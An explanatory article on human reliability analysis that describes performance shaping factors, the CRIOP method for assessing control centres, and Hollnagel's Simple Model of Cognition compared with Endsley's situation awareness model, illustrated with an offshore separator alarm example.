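# Performance shaping factors and the Simple Model of Cognition in assessing human reliability with autonomous systems

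## What human reliability analysis asks, and where CRIOP fits

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task and identifies why. Engineers use it mostly for plants where a wrong or missing action can start an accident or let one escalate. CRIOP, short for Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis, is a Norwegian method for checking whether a control centre gives its operators the support they need, in normal running and in emergencies. Both methods look for the conditions under which people make errors, but CRIOP does not estimate how often those errors will occur. Its users have recently applied it to remotely operated and autonomous systems, where the operator mainly watches a machine.

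In a set of slides, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides human reliability analysis into three steps. The analyst identifies the human errors that could matter, builds them into a model of the whole plant's risk, and estimates the probability of each. This model is usually a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure probabilities of many parts to estimate how often a serious accident would occur. An assessment that includes failure rates for pumps and valves but not for operators in effect treats the operators as perfect.

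The slides also distinguish retrospective from prospective analysis. Retrospective analysis traces an incident back to its causes, as when a regulator reviews an event at a plant. Prospective analysis looks for sources of error in a system that hasn't been built yet, or in an emergency that hasn't happened yet. CRIOP is mostly prospective, though its analysis groups often work from a real accident.

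### Where performance shaping factors came from

A performance shaping factor is a condition, such as training, time or interface design, that improves or worsens human performance. The concept entered the field with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain began developing in the early 1960s at Sandia, an American government laboratory. By 1975 he had described its use for nuclear reactors in a large federal safety study. Swain and Guttmann (1980) issued a draft handbook, and the final version, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in 1983. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) laid out the steps for applying the handbook in a risk assessment.

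Suppose an operator must close a particular valve within ten minutes of an alarm. A probability of failure for "closes the valve" means little on its own, because it depends on whether the label on the panel matches the name in the procedure, whether the operator has practised the task, and what else is going on in the room. Performance shaping factors describe these influences. Swain grouped them into the workplace and its surroundings, the instructions, the nature of the task, the person, and the stresses that act on body and mind. The analyst describes the task first and then works through the conditions around it.

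That sorting also served the 1983 handbook's second stated purpose, which is to help users recognise equipment, procedures and plant policies that make errors likely, so that somebody can improve them. A badly placed gauge, for example, is worth moving whatever number the analyst assigns to it. CRIOP shares only this second purpose.

There is no agreed list of factors. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, found that methods used anything from a few factors to more than 50, that the factors in almost every set depended on one another, and that few methods offered a way to account for this. For example, an operator working at four in the morning is probably also tired, so an analyst who marks down both the hour and the fatigue may have counted one thing twice. Double counting does less harm in a list of discussion prompts than in a calculation. THERP is still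 the best-known method, but NRC staff have since built a newer general method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, and a collection of human error data to support it.

### The dispute over "human error"

All of this assumes that human errors can be identified and counted, which many researchers doubt. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) is the classic statement of that doubt, and it describes the view it opposes roughly as follows. Surveys blamed people for 70 to 75% of anaesthetic incidents and more than 70% of aviation incidents. If those figures measure something real, the human is the unreliable component, and the remedy is to impose stricter rules, remove the culprits, or give people's work to machines.

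Their first objection is that the category "error" groups things with little in common, such as a wrong diagnosis and a slip of the hand. Adding these together makes sense only in a laboratory task from which the experimenter has stripped nearly all content and context. Their second objection is that people rarely apply the label until something has gone badly or nearly so, when they already know the outcome. Experiments on hindsight, which Woods and colleagues review, found that people judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly than when the same decision turns out well, even after a warning about the effect. Yet the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the work, since a doctor can do everything right and lose the patient, and a pilot can make a serious mistake, notice it and land safely.

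The objection that matters most in practice is that the label ends the inquiry too early. If operators repeatedly press switch A when they mean switch B, "the operator confused the switches" is true, and it leads to a reprimand or a reminder. An investigator who keeps going may find that one control does different things in different modes and that the panel doesn't clearly show the mode, which a designer can fix. Woods and colleagues also describe how the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because their observations disagreed. Bessel, another astronomer, later showed that observers differed widely under the methods of the day, which required them to combine judgements of sound and sight. Dismissing assistants would never have solved the problem, which required better instruments and a different task.

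These critics therefore see an error as a symptom and a starting point for investigation. They even leave human reliability analysis out of their book, partly because they think its assumptions come from purely technical systems and fit people badly.

The counting view still has a purpose, because someone who must decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run needs some estimate of what the operators will do, and advice to investigate further doesn't provide one. The critics, for their part, need a standard for calling a piece of work defective whatever its outcome. They consider ideal models of the task, which are often missing for complex work, and written procedures, which often don't match conditions on the job. They then develop a third option, asking what similar practitioners would have done in the same situation. This is sensible, but the answer takes effort to establish and will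 not always be unique. The two camps are closer than their language suggests, since Swain also accepts, through his factors, that conditions shape performance. They still disagree about whether an error rate means much once the conditions vary.

Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues (2025) side with the critics in the current edition of *CRIOP*. They define human error as "unintentional actions or decisions that deviate from expected procedures", often influenced by design shortcomings, unclear guidelines or stress in the surroundings. They treat an error as an unmet expectation, identified in hindsight, and as the starting point for finding causes. But their definition relies on expected procedures, the standard that Woods and colleagues found unreliable, so an assessor has to ask whether a procedure was workable before calling a departure from it an error. The 2025 edition also denies that science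 supports blaming a large share of accidents on human error, yet it cites accident analyses that attribute some 40 to 60% of adverse events to poor design of routines and technology. Analysts also made those attributions after the event, so the hindsight objection applies to blaming designers as well as operators.

### From doing to watching

Automation makes the dispute harder to settle because it changes what the operator does. In supervisory control, a concept developed largely by Thomas Sheridan, a machine runs the process while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. For example, when a car keeps its own speed and lane on a motorway, the driver watches the road and the dashboard and takes the wheel if the car handles something badly. On an offshore platform, the automation system controls the pressure and fluid levels in the vessels that separate oil from gas. The control room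 operator follows the displays and alarms, adjusts a setting now and then, and takes over or shuts equipment down when automatic control is no longer enough.

Handing work to a machine changes what the person has to do. Someone who steers or turns valves by hand gets constant feedback on how the process responds. A supervisor gets that feedback from a display, if the display shows it, and may have little to do for hours and then a great deal to do at once. Woods and colleagues point out that expecting automation to remove the human part of the risk and leave everything else unchanged assumes that the overall task stays the same, whoever or whatever performs it.

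They also describe a pattern of failure that shows why it does not. An automatic system compensates for a fault and so hides the signs by which a person would recognise it. For example, if a tank leaks slowly, its controller may open the feed valve a little wider each minute. The displayed level drops only slightly, so a serious leak looks like a small disturbance. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate, and the level drops fast. Woods and colleagues call this decompensation. An operator who missed the slow first phase may believe that the trouble began with the fast drop.

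Failing to notice that a controller is nearing its limits is harder to analyse than pressing the wrong switch. An analyst can ask how often an operator presses the wrong switch because it happens at a definite moment, but the failure to notice extends over many minutes in which the operator may have done nothing unusual. CRIOP is attractive here because it examines how well the displays, the time available and the training support the operator through those minutes.

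### CRIOP and its editions

CRIOP began as a research project, "Crisis Intervention in Offshore Production", which ran from 1985 to 1990 with support from the oil companies Norsk Hydro, Saga and Elf. The first version appeared in 1990 and dealt with offshore control centres, particularly the human conditions for handling a crisis well. Norsk Hydro then used it on several Norwegian installations, including Oseberg C, Troll B, Njord, Visund and Grane. In 1997 the NORSOK standards for the Norwegian petroleum industry recommended it as a preferred method. The method later took its present, broader name but kept the initials.

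SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that publishes CRIOP, has revised it several times. The change histories in the 2025 edition and the previous edition, *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Bjørkli and colleagues, 2011), give the following sequence.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1990 | First version, with a scenario method and a general checklist |
| 2003 | Checklists revised to match new regulations and the control-centre standard ISO 11064; substantial revision of the scenario method |
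| 2004 | Questions on drillers' cabins; a new checklist for "e-Operations"; simpler structure and language |
| 2008 | A scenario in which automation and safety systems fail together with communications |
| 2011–2013 | New health and safety regulations; standards for camera surveillance |
| 2024 | Updated references |
| April 2025 | New standards for interfaces; material on remote operation, human control and artificial intelligence |
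| July 2025 | Norwegian version of the checklist; missing references added |

Citations of CRIOP should name the edition, because the dates can mislead. The document dated March 2011 has a change history that runs to 2013, and SINTEF updated its references in 2024. The recent major revision came in April 2025, and the July issue made only minor changes to it. *CRIOP 2025* (2025), SINTEF's notice of the April version, traces the update to a research project on meaningful human control of digital systems and to requirements from the oil companies Equinor, Aker BP and Eni. The new edition has already been used on a remotely operated platform, Neptun Deep, on the autonomous ferry Estelle in Stockholm, and in the concept phase of a fleet of autonomous freight vehicles.

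SINTEF, which publishes CRIOP, calls it the leading method of its kind on its project page. The Norwegian institute IFE reports in *Control Room and Interaction Design* that it often uses CRIOP to assess existing control rooms, which suggests some use beyond SINTEF. However, IFE is not a fully independent source, because it had a seat on the steering committee for the 2003 revision.

### Two analyses, and what comes out of them

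After a preparation phase, a CRIOP study has two main parts. The general analysis is a checklist of yes/no questions about the design. In the 2025 edition, it covers seven areas, from control systems and room layout to procedures and training. A typical question is whether operators can reach the communication equipment from where they sit. In the scenario analysis, a group works through an imagined incident event by event. The group chooses a realistic scenario, draws it as a STEP diagram (Sequentially Timed Events Plotting, a chart with one row per actor and time running across), identifies the critical decisions, and examines what could go wrong at each and which safety barriers guard against it.

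In the 2025 edition, Johnsen and colleagues use the checklist for verification and the scenario for validation. Verification establishes that the control centre meets its stated requirements, whether from law, a standard or a contract. Validation establishes that it meets needs that nobody wrote down, which means that people can use it for the job. In one of their sample findings, an operator needs to know during an incident that a maintenance crew has removed a valve. The work permit system may hold that information, so a check for its existence would succeed, but in the scenario the operator cannot look it up in the time available.

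The 2025 edition also describes the checklist as exploring "work as imagined" and the scenario as exploring "work as done". This description fits a control room already in operation, because the operators in the group can report what they actually do. When the design exists only on paper, nobody has done the work yet, so the group relies on informed guesses from people who have done similar work elsewhere. Such people may be scarce for a new kind of autonomous system.

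CRIOP recommends one study during conceptual design, another during detailed design and a third after about a year of operation. Findings from early studies are cheaper to act on. The 2025 edition gives the example of a change that costs 10 to 100 dollars in the analysis phase and 10,000 to 100,000 dollars once the centre is running. The 2011 edition has the same thousandfold rise in kroner, starting from 1 to 10, so the figures are best read as an illustration of how steeply the cost rises.

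A CRIOP study produces a list of weak points, places in the scenario or the design where the operator is poorly supported, each with a recommendation and a person responsible for it. The group may rank the findings by vote or as high, medium or low importance, but the study does not produce probabilities. For the removed valve, the sample recommendation is a permit system with linked key locks, so that nobody can start the equipment before both related components have passed a check, and its importance is rated low. The entry does not estimate the probability that an operator would start the pump by mistake. Of the NRC's three steps, CRIOP covers identification thoroughly, but quantification requires other methods.

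An assessor starting out therefore needs to work in order, first choosing a model of how operators think, because the choice affects which failures the group will look for. The July 2025 edition uses Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness (perceiving a situation, understanding it and projecting what comes next) as its main framework. It keeps Erik Hollnagel's Simple Model of Cognition, with its four functions of observation, interpretation, planning and execution, as an option. Next, the assessor learns the model's questions well enough to put them to a group of experienced operators, and runs a scenario with that group. The assessor then checks for anything the questions did not cover, which needs most care where a machine does most of the work, and afterwards adapts the questions to the system at hand. The assessor estimates error probabilities only if a client or regulator asks for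 a figure, and must use a method other than CRIOP to do so.

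## How the Simple Model of Cognition works

The Simple Model of Cognition divides an operator's work into four functions: observing a signal, interpreting it, planning a response and carrying it out. In the 2011 edition of CRIOP, Johnsen and colleagues made it the framework for the scenario analysis because they needed a way to break the operator's thinking into parts. The 2025 edition makes the model optional but keeps almost all the questions that go with it.

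### Where the model came from

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, drew on the work of Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø, the Danish national laboratory. In the 1970s Rasmussen broke down plant operators' response to a fault into a series of steps. In his best-known version, the decision ladder, the operator notices that something needs attention, gathers information, identifies the state of the plant, weighs what that state means for the goals of the work, chooses a task, works out a procedure and carries it out. Rasmussen also drew shortcuts across the ladder, because experienced operators often go straight from recognizing a familiar pattern to responding.

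Hollnagel and the Italian engineer Pietro Carlo Cacciabue reduced this kind of scheme to four functions in 1991. Grant (1997), in *Cognitive Architecture for Modelling Human Error in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, traces the model to their paper and a 1993 book by Hollnagel, and mentions that Cacciabue, Pedrali and Hollnagel used it early on to analyse an aircraft accident. That version also had a memory. Johnsen and colleagues took their version, which has no memory, from Hollnagel's 1998 book on the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM). The omission matters in a control room, where operators sometimes have to remember things that no screen shows.

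The model dates from a period when researchers were shifting their attention from what operators did to what they thought. In *CREAM*, an introduction written in about 2002, Hollnagel places tasks on a scale from "doing" to "thinking". Manual skills and following a procedure are near the "doing" end, while diagnosis and planning are near the "thinking" end. Analysts can study errors in manual work through visible acts alone, as those using THERP largely did. As machines took over more manual work, analysts needed terms for mistakes that happen before anyone touches a control.

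Grant distinguishes computer simulations of a skill, which researchers can run and compare with a person doing a similar task, from general descriptions of thinking, which are hard to test. The Simple Model of Cognition is a general description, and Grant calls it "basically an ordering of the four presumed stages of cognition". It has no mechanism for predicting when an operator will misread a display. Grant also argues that models which neither explain nor predict error are of limited use in designing safety-critical systems, and the model is weak by that standard. In CRIOP, however, it only has to supply headings, and people who know the plant provide the explanations under them.

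### One alarm through the four functions

Suppose an oil separator on an offshore platform begins to lose pressure at night because gas is leaking from a flange. A low-pressure alarm sounds in the control room. The operator on duty doesn't know about the leak, but knows that the separator's pressure sensor has given two false alarms in the past month.

**Observation and identification** turns raw signals, here a sound and a flashing line of text, into an identified signal, so that the operator knows the alarm is for low pressure and which separator it concerns. This function fails when the signal does not appear, or when the operator doesn't pick it out or misreads it. Two of the sample findings in the 2011 edition by Johnsen and colleagues concern this function. Switching from one pump to another sets off so many alarms that an additional one is hard to identify, and some alarm texts are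 too general or too abbreviated to show what the problem is.

During interpretation, the operator combines the identified signal with other readings and knowledge of the plant to work out what is happening. Johnsen and colleagues describe this as selecting relevant cues from a potentially large pool and organising them into a meaningful whole, and they regard the risk of misunderstanding as critical at this point. The operator in the example remembers the false alarms and wrongly concludes that the sensor has failed again, even though nothing on the screen was misleading. In another sample finding, a manual valve does not appear on the control room displays, so the operator has to remember where it is. An operator who forgets will have an incomplete picture, however carefully they read the screens.

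**Planning and choice.** The operator uses their interpretation of the situation to choose a response, which may be to wait. Johnsen and colleagues include judging whether a decision is necessary. They also allow for different ways of deciding, from recognition-primed decisions, in which an experienced person recognises a familiar type of situation and does what usually works, to searching for the best available option. Planning can fail even when the interpretation is correct. An operator who suspects a leak might still follow the routine for an ordinary pressure drop and restrict the gas outlet to restore pressure, which would keep gas flowing to the leak.

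In **action and execution**, the operator carries out the chosen plan, which changes the plant and produces new signals to observe. The operator may carry out the action badly, out of sequence or not at all, for instance by closing a valve on the neighbouring separator. The operator may also lack the means to act. In one sample finding, nobody can start an oil pump from the control room, so the control room operator needs a field operator's help. Johnsen and colleagues also place motivation and shortcuts under this function, which is debatable. Someone who skips a step to save time has usually decided to skip it, so a group would probably learn more by discussing the shortcut under planning.

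Separating the functions is useful because the later ones can look sound even when an earlier one has failed. Having wrongly decided that the sensor is broken, the operator promptly calls an instrument technician, which would be the right response to a broken sensor. Someone reading the log afterwards would see only that the operator failed to shut the separator down, and might recommend more practice in shutdowns, although the operator already knows how to do them. Displaying a second pressure reading or the state of the nearby gas detectors next to the alarm would have helped.

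### The order varies, and some of the steps are hidden

Analysts should not expect operators to perform the model's functions in a set order, although published descriptions make them look like a fixed sequence. Grant calls the model an ordering, and Johnsen and colleagues number the functions as stages, with action as the "fourth and final" one. A well-trained operator who hears a familiar alarm may respond at once, with hardly any planning. An operator who doubts the sensor may act in order to observe, by calling up a second reading or sending a colleague to look at the separator. During a start-up, the operator begins with a plan and then watches for the readings that should appear if the plan is working.

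Johnsen and colleagues tell the group to ignore questions that have little bearing on an event, so skipping a function is easy. Going back to an earlier function is harder to record and easy to overlook, although it takes time that the operator may not have. If the operator checks another reading and then radios a field operator, the group should enter these as separate events in the STEP diagram and ask the questions about each. Otherwise it will treat the response as one quick pass from alarm to action and underestimate how long it takes.

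The functions also differ in how much evidence they leave. A log records that an operator opened a display or closed a valve, and a camera can record where the operator was looking, but the analyst has to infer the operator's interpretations and plans. Recordings capture observation only partly, because people can look at a number without taking it in.

*Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981) describes the steps of this inference for nuclear operators. The analyst first arranges fragments such as computer logs, checklists and interviews along a time line. This takes little interpretation, and the resulting description still uses the operators' own terms. The analyst then redescribes the same events in formal terms, typically from theories of information processing and decision making. Hollnagel and colleagues consider this step much more elaborate and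 say it requires special concepts and methods. Only then can the analyst compare many events, describe how operators typically perform, and treat error mechanisms as typical deviations from that pattern.

In the separator example, the log might show that the operator acknowledged the alarm at 03:10, opened the pressure trend at 03:11 and phoned the technician at 03:14. These entries are equally consistent with an operator who has decided that the sensor is broken and one who suspects a leak and wants to rule out the sensor before stopping production. The two operators need different help, but the analyst cannot tell them apart from the timeline alone. In a research simulator, the experimenter can ask operators to think aloud, or replay the session and ask for comments. Both methods narrow the possibilities, although an operator commenting on a replay already knows how the incident ended.

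Hollnagel had early doubts about how much such models prove. In *Inductive and Deductive Approaches to Modelling of Human Decision Making* (1984), he compared models built from observations with models derived from formal decision theory. The results were very similar, and he concluded that modelling decisions is basically interpretation. On this view, an analyst's ability to sort an incident into four functions is poor evidence that the operator's mind went through four steps.

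A CRIOP scenario has no log because the incident is imaginary, so the group relies on what its members think an operator would notice, conclude and do. In both the 2011 and 2025 editions, Johnsen and colleagues give conflicting advice on how to record this. They first tell the group to include mental events in the STEP diagram, such as what an actor perceives or intends, but later write that the diagram contains only operator actions and that the questions bring out the thinking behind them. It is safer to keep mental events out of the diagram, or at least to mark them clearly. Otherwise a box for "operator realises there is a leak" will look as well established as a box for "valve closes".

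### Endsley's three levels

Endsley, an American engineer, developed her model to describe what a person knows about a changing situation. In the 2025 edition, Johnsen and colleagues illustrate its three levels with a warning light. At the perception level, the operator sees the light flashing on a panel. At the comprehension level, they understand that it indicates a pressure drop that could affect the system's stability. At the projection level, they anticipate that a continuing drop may trigger an automatic shutdown.

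Her model and Hollnagel's match closely at the start and then diverge.

| Simple Model of Cognition | Endsley's model | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Observation / identification | Perception | Nearly the same: the operator detects a signal and recognises what it is |
| Interpretation | Comprehension | Close: Hollnagel describes the work of making sense of the signal, and Endsley the understanding that results |
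| No separate function | Projection | A forecast of what the process will do next |
| Planning / choice | No level | A choice of what to do, which in Endsley's account comes after situation awareness |
| Action / execution | No level | Carrying out the choice, which also comes after situation awareness |

Projection differs from planning, although both come third and both concern the future. A projection is a belief about the plant, such as "the separator will shut itself down in about six minutes", while a plan is a decision about what to do. An operator can foresee the shutdown without knowing how to prevent it, or follow the correct procedure without knowing where the pressure is heading. The 2025 edition does not clearly separate the two. In its example of projection, the operator anticipates the shutdown "and prepares to intervene", which is planning. It also places the old planning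 questions under projection.

Each model draws attention to something the other leaves out. In the case of the slowly leaking tank, the operator's most useful thought is that the feed valve will soon be fully open and the controller will then no longer mask the leak. Endsley's model has a level for that thought, whereas an analyst using Hollnagel's four functions has to remember to raise it under interpretation or planning. A model of situation awareness has no place for the pump that nobody can start from the control room, because the operator may perceive, understand and foresee everything correctly and still be unable to act.

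### CRIOP's change of model

Johnsen and colleagues used Hollnagel's model in the 2011 edition and its 2024 reissue, and replaced it with Endsley's in the July 2025 edition. In the new passage, they mention Hollnagel's model as another possible basis for reflection but do not give a reason for the change.

*Bakgrunn og resultater fra MAS prosjektet* (Johnsen, Aminoff et al., 2025) reports on the research project behind the update. Its summary describes the changes to CRIOP as minor, with about 20 questions added and 10 removed, and does not mention the new model. However, it lists poor situation awareness and difficult alarm handling in complex systems among the main findings. The 2025 edition of CRIOP also emphasizes situation awareness. Its table of accidents includes the 2017 collisions of two American destroyers, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, in which 17 people died, and gives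 the bridge teams' loss of situation awareness as one of the common causes. It also includes an analysis of situation awareness in its list of the ten most important things to check in a project. Johnsen and his co-authors probably chose the new model so that the scenario analysis would use the same concept as the rest of the method.

Situation awareness already had a place in the 2011 edition, as something the operator develops during interpretation, so the change is less abrupt than it looks. But the change fits awkwardly with the project's aim of meaningful human control. Johnsen and colleagues explain in their project report that such control requires a real ability to understand, decide and act, whereas Endsley's three levels cover only understanding. The 2025 edition makes up for this by keeping the questions about action, though no longer under a separate heading.

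The four functions are a better starting point than Endsley's levels when an assessor is unsure whether the operator can do what the situation requires, for example because remote controls may not respond. The group should then also ask what the process will do next if nobody intervenes. If the group starts from Endsley's levels instead, someone has to make sure it still spends enough time on the questions about deciding and acting.

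### Hollnagel's disclaimer

Hollnagel has abandoned CREAM, the method from which CRIOP took the model. In a disclaimer he added to his introduction to CREAM in 2012, he calls the method obsolete and gives three reasons. It focuses on how actions can fail, when it should look at how performance varies. It examines only one component of the system, the human. It also indirectly supports the concept of "error", which he considers empty. He also writes that explaining human performance by "cognitive processes" is "a myopic information processing view", and that the idea of measuring the reliability of such processes is a by-product of probabilistic risk assessment.

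His criticisms concern CREAM as a whole, and he does not mention the Simple Model of Cognition by name. The remark about reliability hardly applies to CRIOP's use of the model, because a CRIOP group does not calculate how reliable an operator's interpretation is. The objection to "error" applies in part. The 2025 edition defines a weak point as a design or system shortcoming, and explicitly not as operator fault, but it still requires scenarios in which human error is vital to the outcome.

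The criticism that CREAM looks only at failure applies more fully. CRIOP groups ask how information could mislead and which wrong decisions an operator could make, but they have few prompts for asking how the night shift normally copes with an unreliable sensor or why that usually works. The objection to studying one component also applies. The STEP diagram has a row for each actor, and the performance shaping factors cover teamwork and procedures, but the group asks the questions about cognitive functions only for events that involve a control room operator. There is no corresponding set of questions about how an automatic controller came to misjudge a situation.

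The model is plainly an information processing model, and Johnsen and colleagues call it one in the 2011 edition. Calling it "myopic" would be a serious criticism if CRIOP presented the four functions as an explanation of how operators think, but CRIOP uses them as prompts for discussion. "Could the operator misinterpret this?" is a good question if it leads an experienced operator to mention the sensor's false alarms, whether or not interpretation is a distinct process in the brain. The danger is that a group focuses on one person's thoughts at one moment and never discusses what happened on the previous shift. Endsley's model has the same problem because it also begins with what an individual perceives and understands, so changing models in the 2025 edition does not answer the criticism.

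Others share Hollnagel's wish to move on from individual error. The 2021 review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* concludes that research on error has been useful, but that the field must now turn to failures of whole systems.

Hollnagel's alternative is FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which he describes in the disclaimer as what CREAM could have been if he had known then what he knew later. In slides from the same year, *Resilience Engineering and FRAM Today*, Hollnagel (2012) explains that an analyst can either fit events into an existing model or build a model of the particular system's functions and base the analysis on that. A CRIOP group takes the first approach when it uses the four functions, while FRAM takes the second. One of FRAM's principles is that people always adjust their work to the conditions they meet, and that these adjustments are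 approximate.

The analyst lists the functions that must be carried out for the work to succeed and describes each by six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, control and timing. For the separator, one function might be "respond to the pressure alarm" and another "test the pressure sensor". The analyst then asks how each normally varies. Technicians usually phone the control room before they test a sensor, but skip the call when they are busy. Operators usually check every alarm, but check less carefully when most alarms turn out to be tests. Both habits are reasonable and cause no trouble on most nights, but together they make it likely that an operator will dismiss a real leak as a test, even though no colleague would say that anyone had made an error.

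The four functions would not easily lead a group to that finding, because the problem lies in the relation between two people's habits. But FRAM takes more work because the analyst has to build a new model for every system. In his slides, Hollnagel lists advice on how to avoid getting lost in detail as one of the improvements the method needed. A CRIOP group, by contrast, can start with ready-made headings. When a scenario depends on several people or machines adjusting to one another, the group can borrow FRAM's central question and ask how each of them normally does the job before asking what the operator could get wrong.

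## What the CRIOP question tables ask

In a CRIOP scenario analysis, the group applies the four functions of the Simple Model of Cognition by working through written questions. The 2011 edition by Johnsen and colleagues, which SINTEF reissued in 2024, has 12 questions on observation, 6 on interpretation, 6 on planning and 11 on action, for a total of 35. A separate checklist adds 36 questions on ten performance shaping factors. The last question is numbered 72, but there are only 71 questions because the numbering skips number 36.

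Each function has its own table with three columns: the question, a blank space for comments, and a list of the ten factors. The group uses the list, which is the same in all four tables, as a reminder to follow up its answers. The tables have no boxes to tick, unlike the checklists in CRIOP's general analysis. The last question in each table is whether anything else influences the function, and the other 31 questions have specific subjects.

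### The questions on the four functions

Observation questions that sound trivial, such as who receives the information (question 1) and where it appears (question 5), matter in a control room with two operators, where each may assume that the other has dealt with an alarm. Question 2, whether the operator can easily perceive the information in all relevant contexts, covers a display that is clear on an ordinary day but hard to pick out among fifty other alarms. Groups can easily skip question 10, what happens if the information does not appear, because people discussing an alarm tend to assume that it sounded.

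In the observation questions, the group asks whether the operator has other sources of information at the same time (6), whether these could contradict the main one (7), and whether any rule defines which to trust (8). In the leaking oil separator case, wind might carry the gas away from the nearest detector, so the pressure alarm would indicate a leak but the detector would not. The group should find out which one the operator is supposed to trust.

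The group returns to this conflict under interpretation, where question 16 is which source people consider most trustworthy. Asking both 8 and 16 is useful because the answers can differ. A procedure may give priority to the gas detector while every operator on the platform goes by the pressure trend. Question 14 is whether the order in which information arrives affects how people interpret it. An operator who has just heard that a technician is testing sensors will probably assume the next low-pressure alarm is part of the test. Question 17, how the operator judges the reliability of the information, is most likely to bring up the sensor's two recent false alarms.

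Under planning, the group identifies the planning and decisions the event requires (19 and 20), any alternatives (21), and how missing information would affect the decision (22). Question 23 covers the wrong decisions the operator could make. Johnsen and colleagues give examples such as using the wrong rule, using a rule in the wrong situation, using no rule, and memory errors. Restricting the gas outlet during a leak, for example, applies a sound rule in the wrong situation. Most of these examples are about rules, so they help less when nobody has written a rule for the scenario.

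Action questions 27 and 28 follow a traditional division between omission and commission. Question 27 covers what happens if the operator does not act, and question 28 covers what happens if the operator acts incorrectly or out of sequence. Bedford and Bayley (2008) point out in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* that Hollnagel's CREAM method does not use this division. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, an entry in a catalogue of analysis methods, lists the categories he used instead: timing, duration, sequence, object, force, direction, distance and speed. A CRIOP group can use these categories to make question 28 more specific. For example, closing the valve on the neighbouring separator is an error of object, and closing the right valve after the gas has spread is an error of timing.

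Questions 29, 32 and 33 work best together. They cover the result the operator expects from an action, what the operator can correct if the result is different, and whether the operator can verify the result. Suppose a display confirms the operator's command to close a valve but does not show whether the valve moved. An operator who expects the flow to drop within a minute will suspect a stuck valve if it doesn't. Without that expectation, the operator may go on to the next task. Other action questions cover whether the operator has the means to act (30), whether shortcuts are possible (31) and whether personal motivation could affect the action (34).

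### The questions on the ten factors

The factor questions concern the conditions behind an answer. The table paraphrases one question for each factor and gives an example of a failure it could reveal.

| Factor | Questions | A typical question | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and training | 37–41 | Has the operator trained for this specific task? | The operator knows the task only from a manual |
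| Procedures | 42–45 | Is it possible to follow the procedure? | A procedure exists, but nobody can complete it in time |
| Human-system interface | 46–49 | Is the necessary information available in time and understandable? | The reading appears after the operator has had to decide |
| Teamwork | 50–56 | Does the receiver confirm the message? | The sender wrongly believes that a warning got through |
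| Number of goals | 57–58 | Does the operator have guidelines on which task comes first? | The operator keeps production going when safety requires a shutdown |
| Time of day | 59–60 | Would it matter if the event happened at another time? | At night, nobody is available to inspect the separator |
| Time available | 61–62 | Does the operator have enough time for the task? | The operator responds correctly but too late |
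| Work environment | 63–64 | Does the psychosocial environment allow the operator to do the task well? | The operator hesitates to stop production for fear of criticism |
| Emergency response | 65–69 | Are roles still clear if a team member fails to show up? | Nobody takes over the absent person's task |
| Interventions | 70–72 | What information do operators get about their own errors? | A mistake goes unnoticed until it is too late to correct |

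In CRIOP's checklist, "interventions" means finding and correcting errors that the operator has already made. The name is easy to misread because, in supervisory control, an intervention usually means that a person steps in when the machine needs help.

The four procedure questions cover, in turn, whether a procedure exists, whether the operator can access it, whether it is possible to follow (Question 44), and whether its steps are in the right order. An auditor with a document list can tell whether a procedure exists, but usually only people who have tried to use it can say whether it is possible to follow.

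Under Question 39, the group asks why if the operator has not been trained for the task. The task may be new, or no simulator may be able to reproduce it, and each reason calls for a different recommendation. Most of the other factor questions cover only whether a condition is good or bad, so the group has to ask why without being prompted.

### Matching factors to events

In both editions, the group first asks about the operator's thinking and actions, then selects the factor questions that suit the event. Johnsen and colleagues give two examples in the 2011 edition. If the operator is receiving information, questions about the interface may be appropriate. If the operator is making a decision, the group may ask about training, procedures and the time available. This keeps the discussion close to the event. A group that began with training would probably hear general complaints about the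 training budget. If the group has already established that the operator might dismiss the alarm, it can ask whether training ever includes a real leak after a run of false alarms.

The rule is only a suggestion, and it leaves gaps. The 2011 edition has no example for interpretation or action. Its example for decisions omits goal conflicts (57), although an operator who is unsure about a leak will know that shutting down a separator reduces production. A group that followed only the examples might also respond to the misread alarm by recommending a better display, without asking about the hour or the training. It is safer to start with the suggested factors and then work through the whole list in the right-hand column.

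Johnsen and colleagues also leave open how detailed the group's analysis has to be. In their step-by-step guidelines, they tell the group to use the factor checklist "if more detailed information is needed", so a group with little time could leave it out and still follow the method. It would then have a list of possible mistakes with little about their causes, and its recommendations would be worse.

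Before leaving each operator action, the group also asks how a different action at that point could produce a harmful outcome. This question is not in the tables, but it is important because the scenario on the wall shows only one course of events, and the table questions apply most naturally to what the group has already drawn.

### How the factors compare with CREAM's conditions

Johnsen and colleagues say they chose the factors to represent common root causes of accidents in various industries. Their list closely resembles the nine "common performance conditions" that a CREAM analyst uses to describe the setting of a task, though they don't attribute it to CREAM. Bedford and Bayley reproduce Hollnagel's table of these conditions, and the catalogue entry defines each one. *Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation*, an application of CREAM to metalworking, has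 the same nine.

| CRIOP factor (2011) | CREAM condition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and training | Adequacy of training and expertise | CREAM also counts operating experience; CRIOP's questions focus on the specific task |
| Procedures | Availability of procedures and plans | CREAM includes familiar routines and rules of thumb; CRIOP's questions are about written procedures |
| Human-system interface | Adequacy of the interface and operational support | CREAM explicitly includes decision aids |
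| Teamwork | Crew collaboration quality | CREAM covers trust and social climate; CRIOP's questions are nearly all about communication |
| Number of goals | Number of simultaneous goals | CREAM compares the number of tasks with the person's capacity; CRIOP's questions are about conflicts and priorities |
| Time of day | Time of day | CREAM considers whether the person's body clock has adjusted; CRIOP adds the shift pattern |
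| Time available | Available time | CRIOP adds workload |
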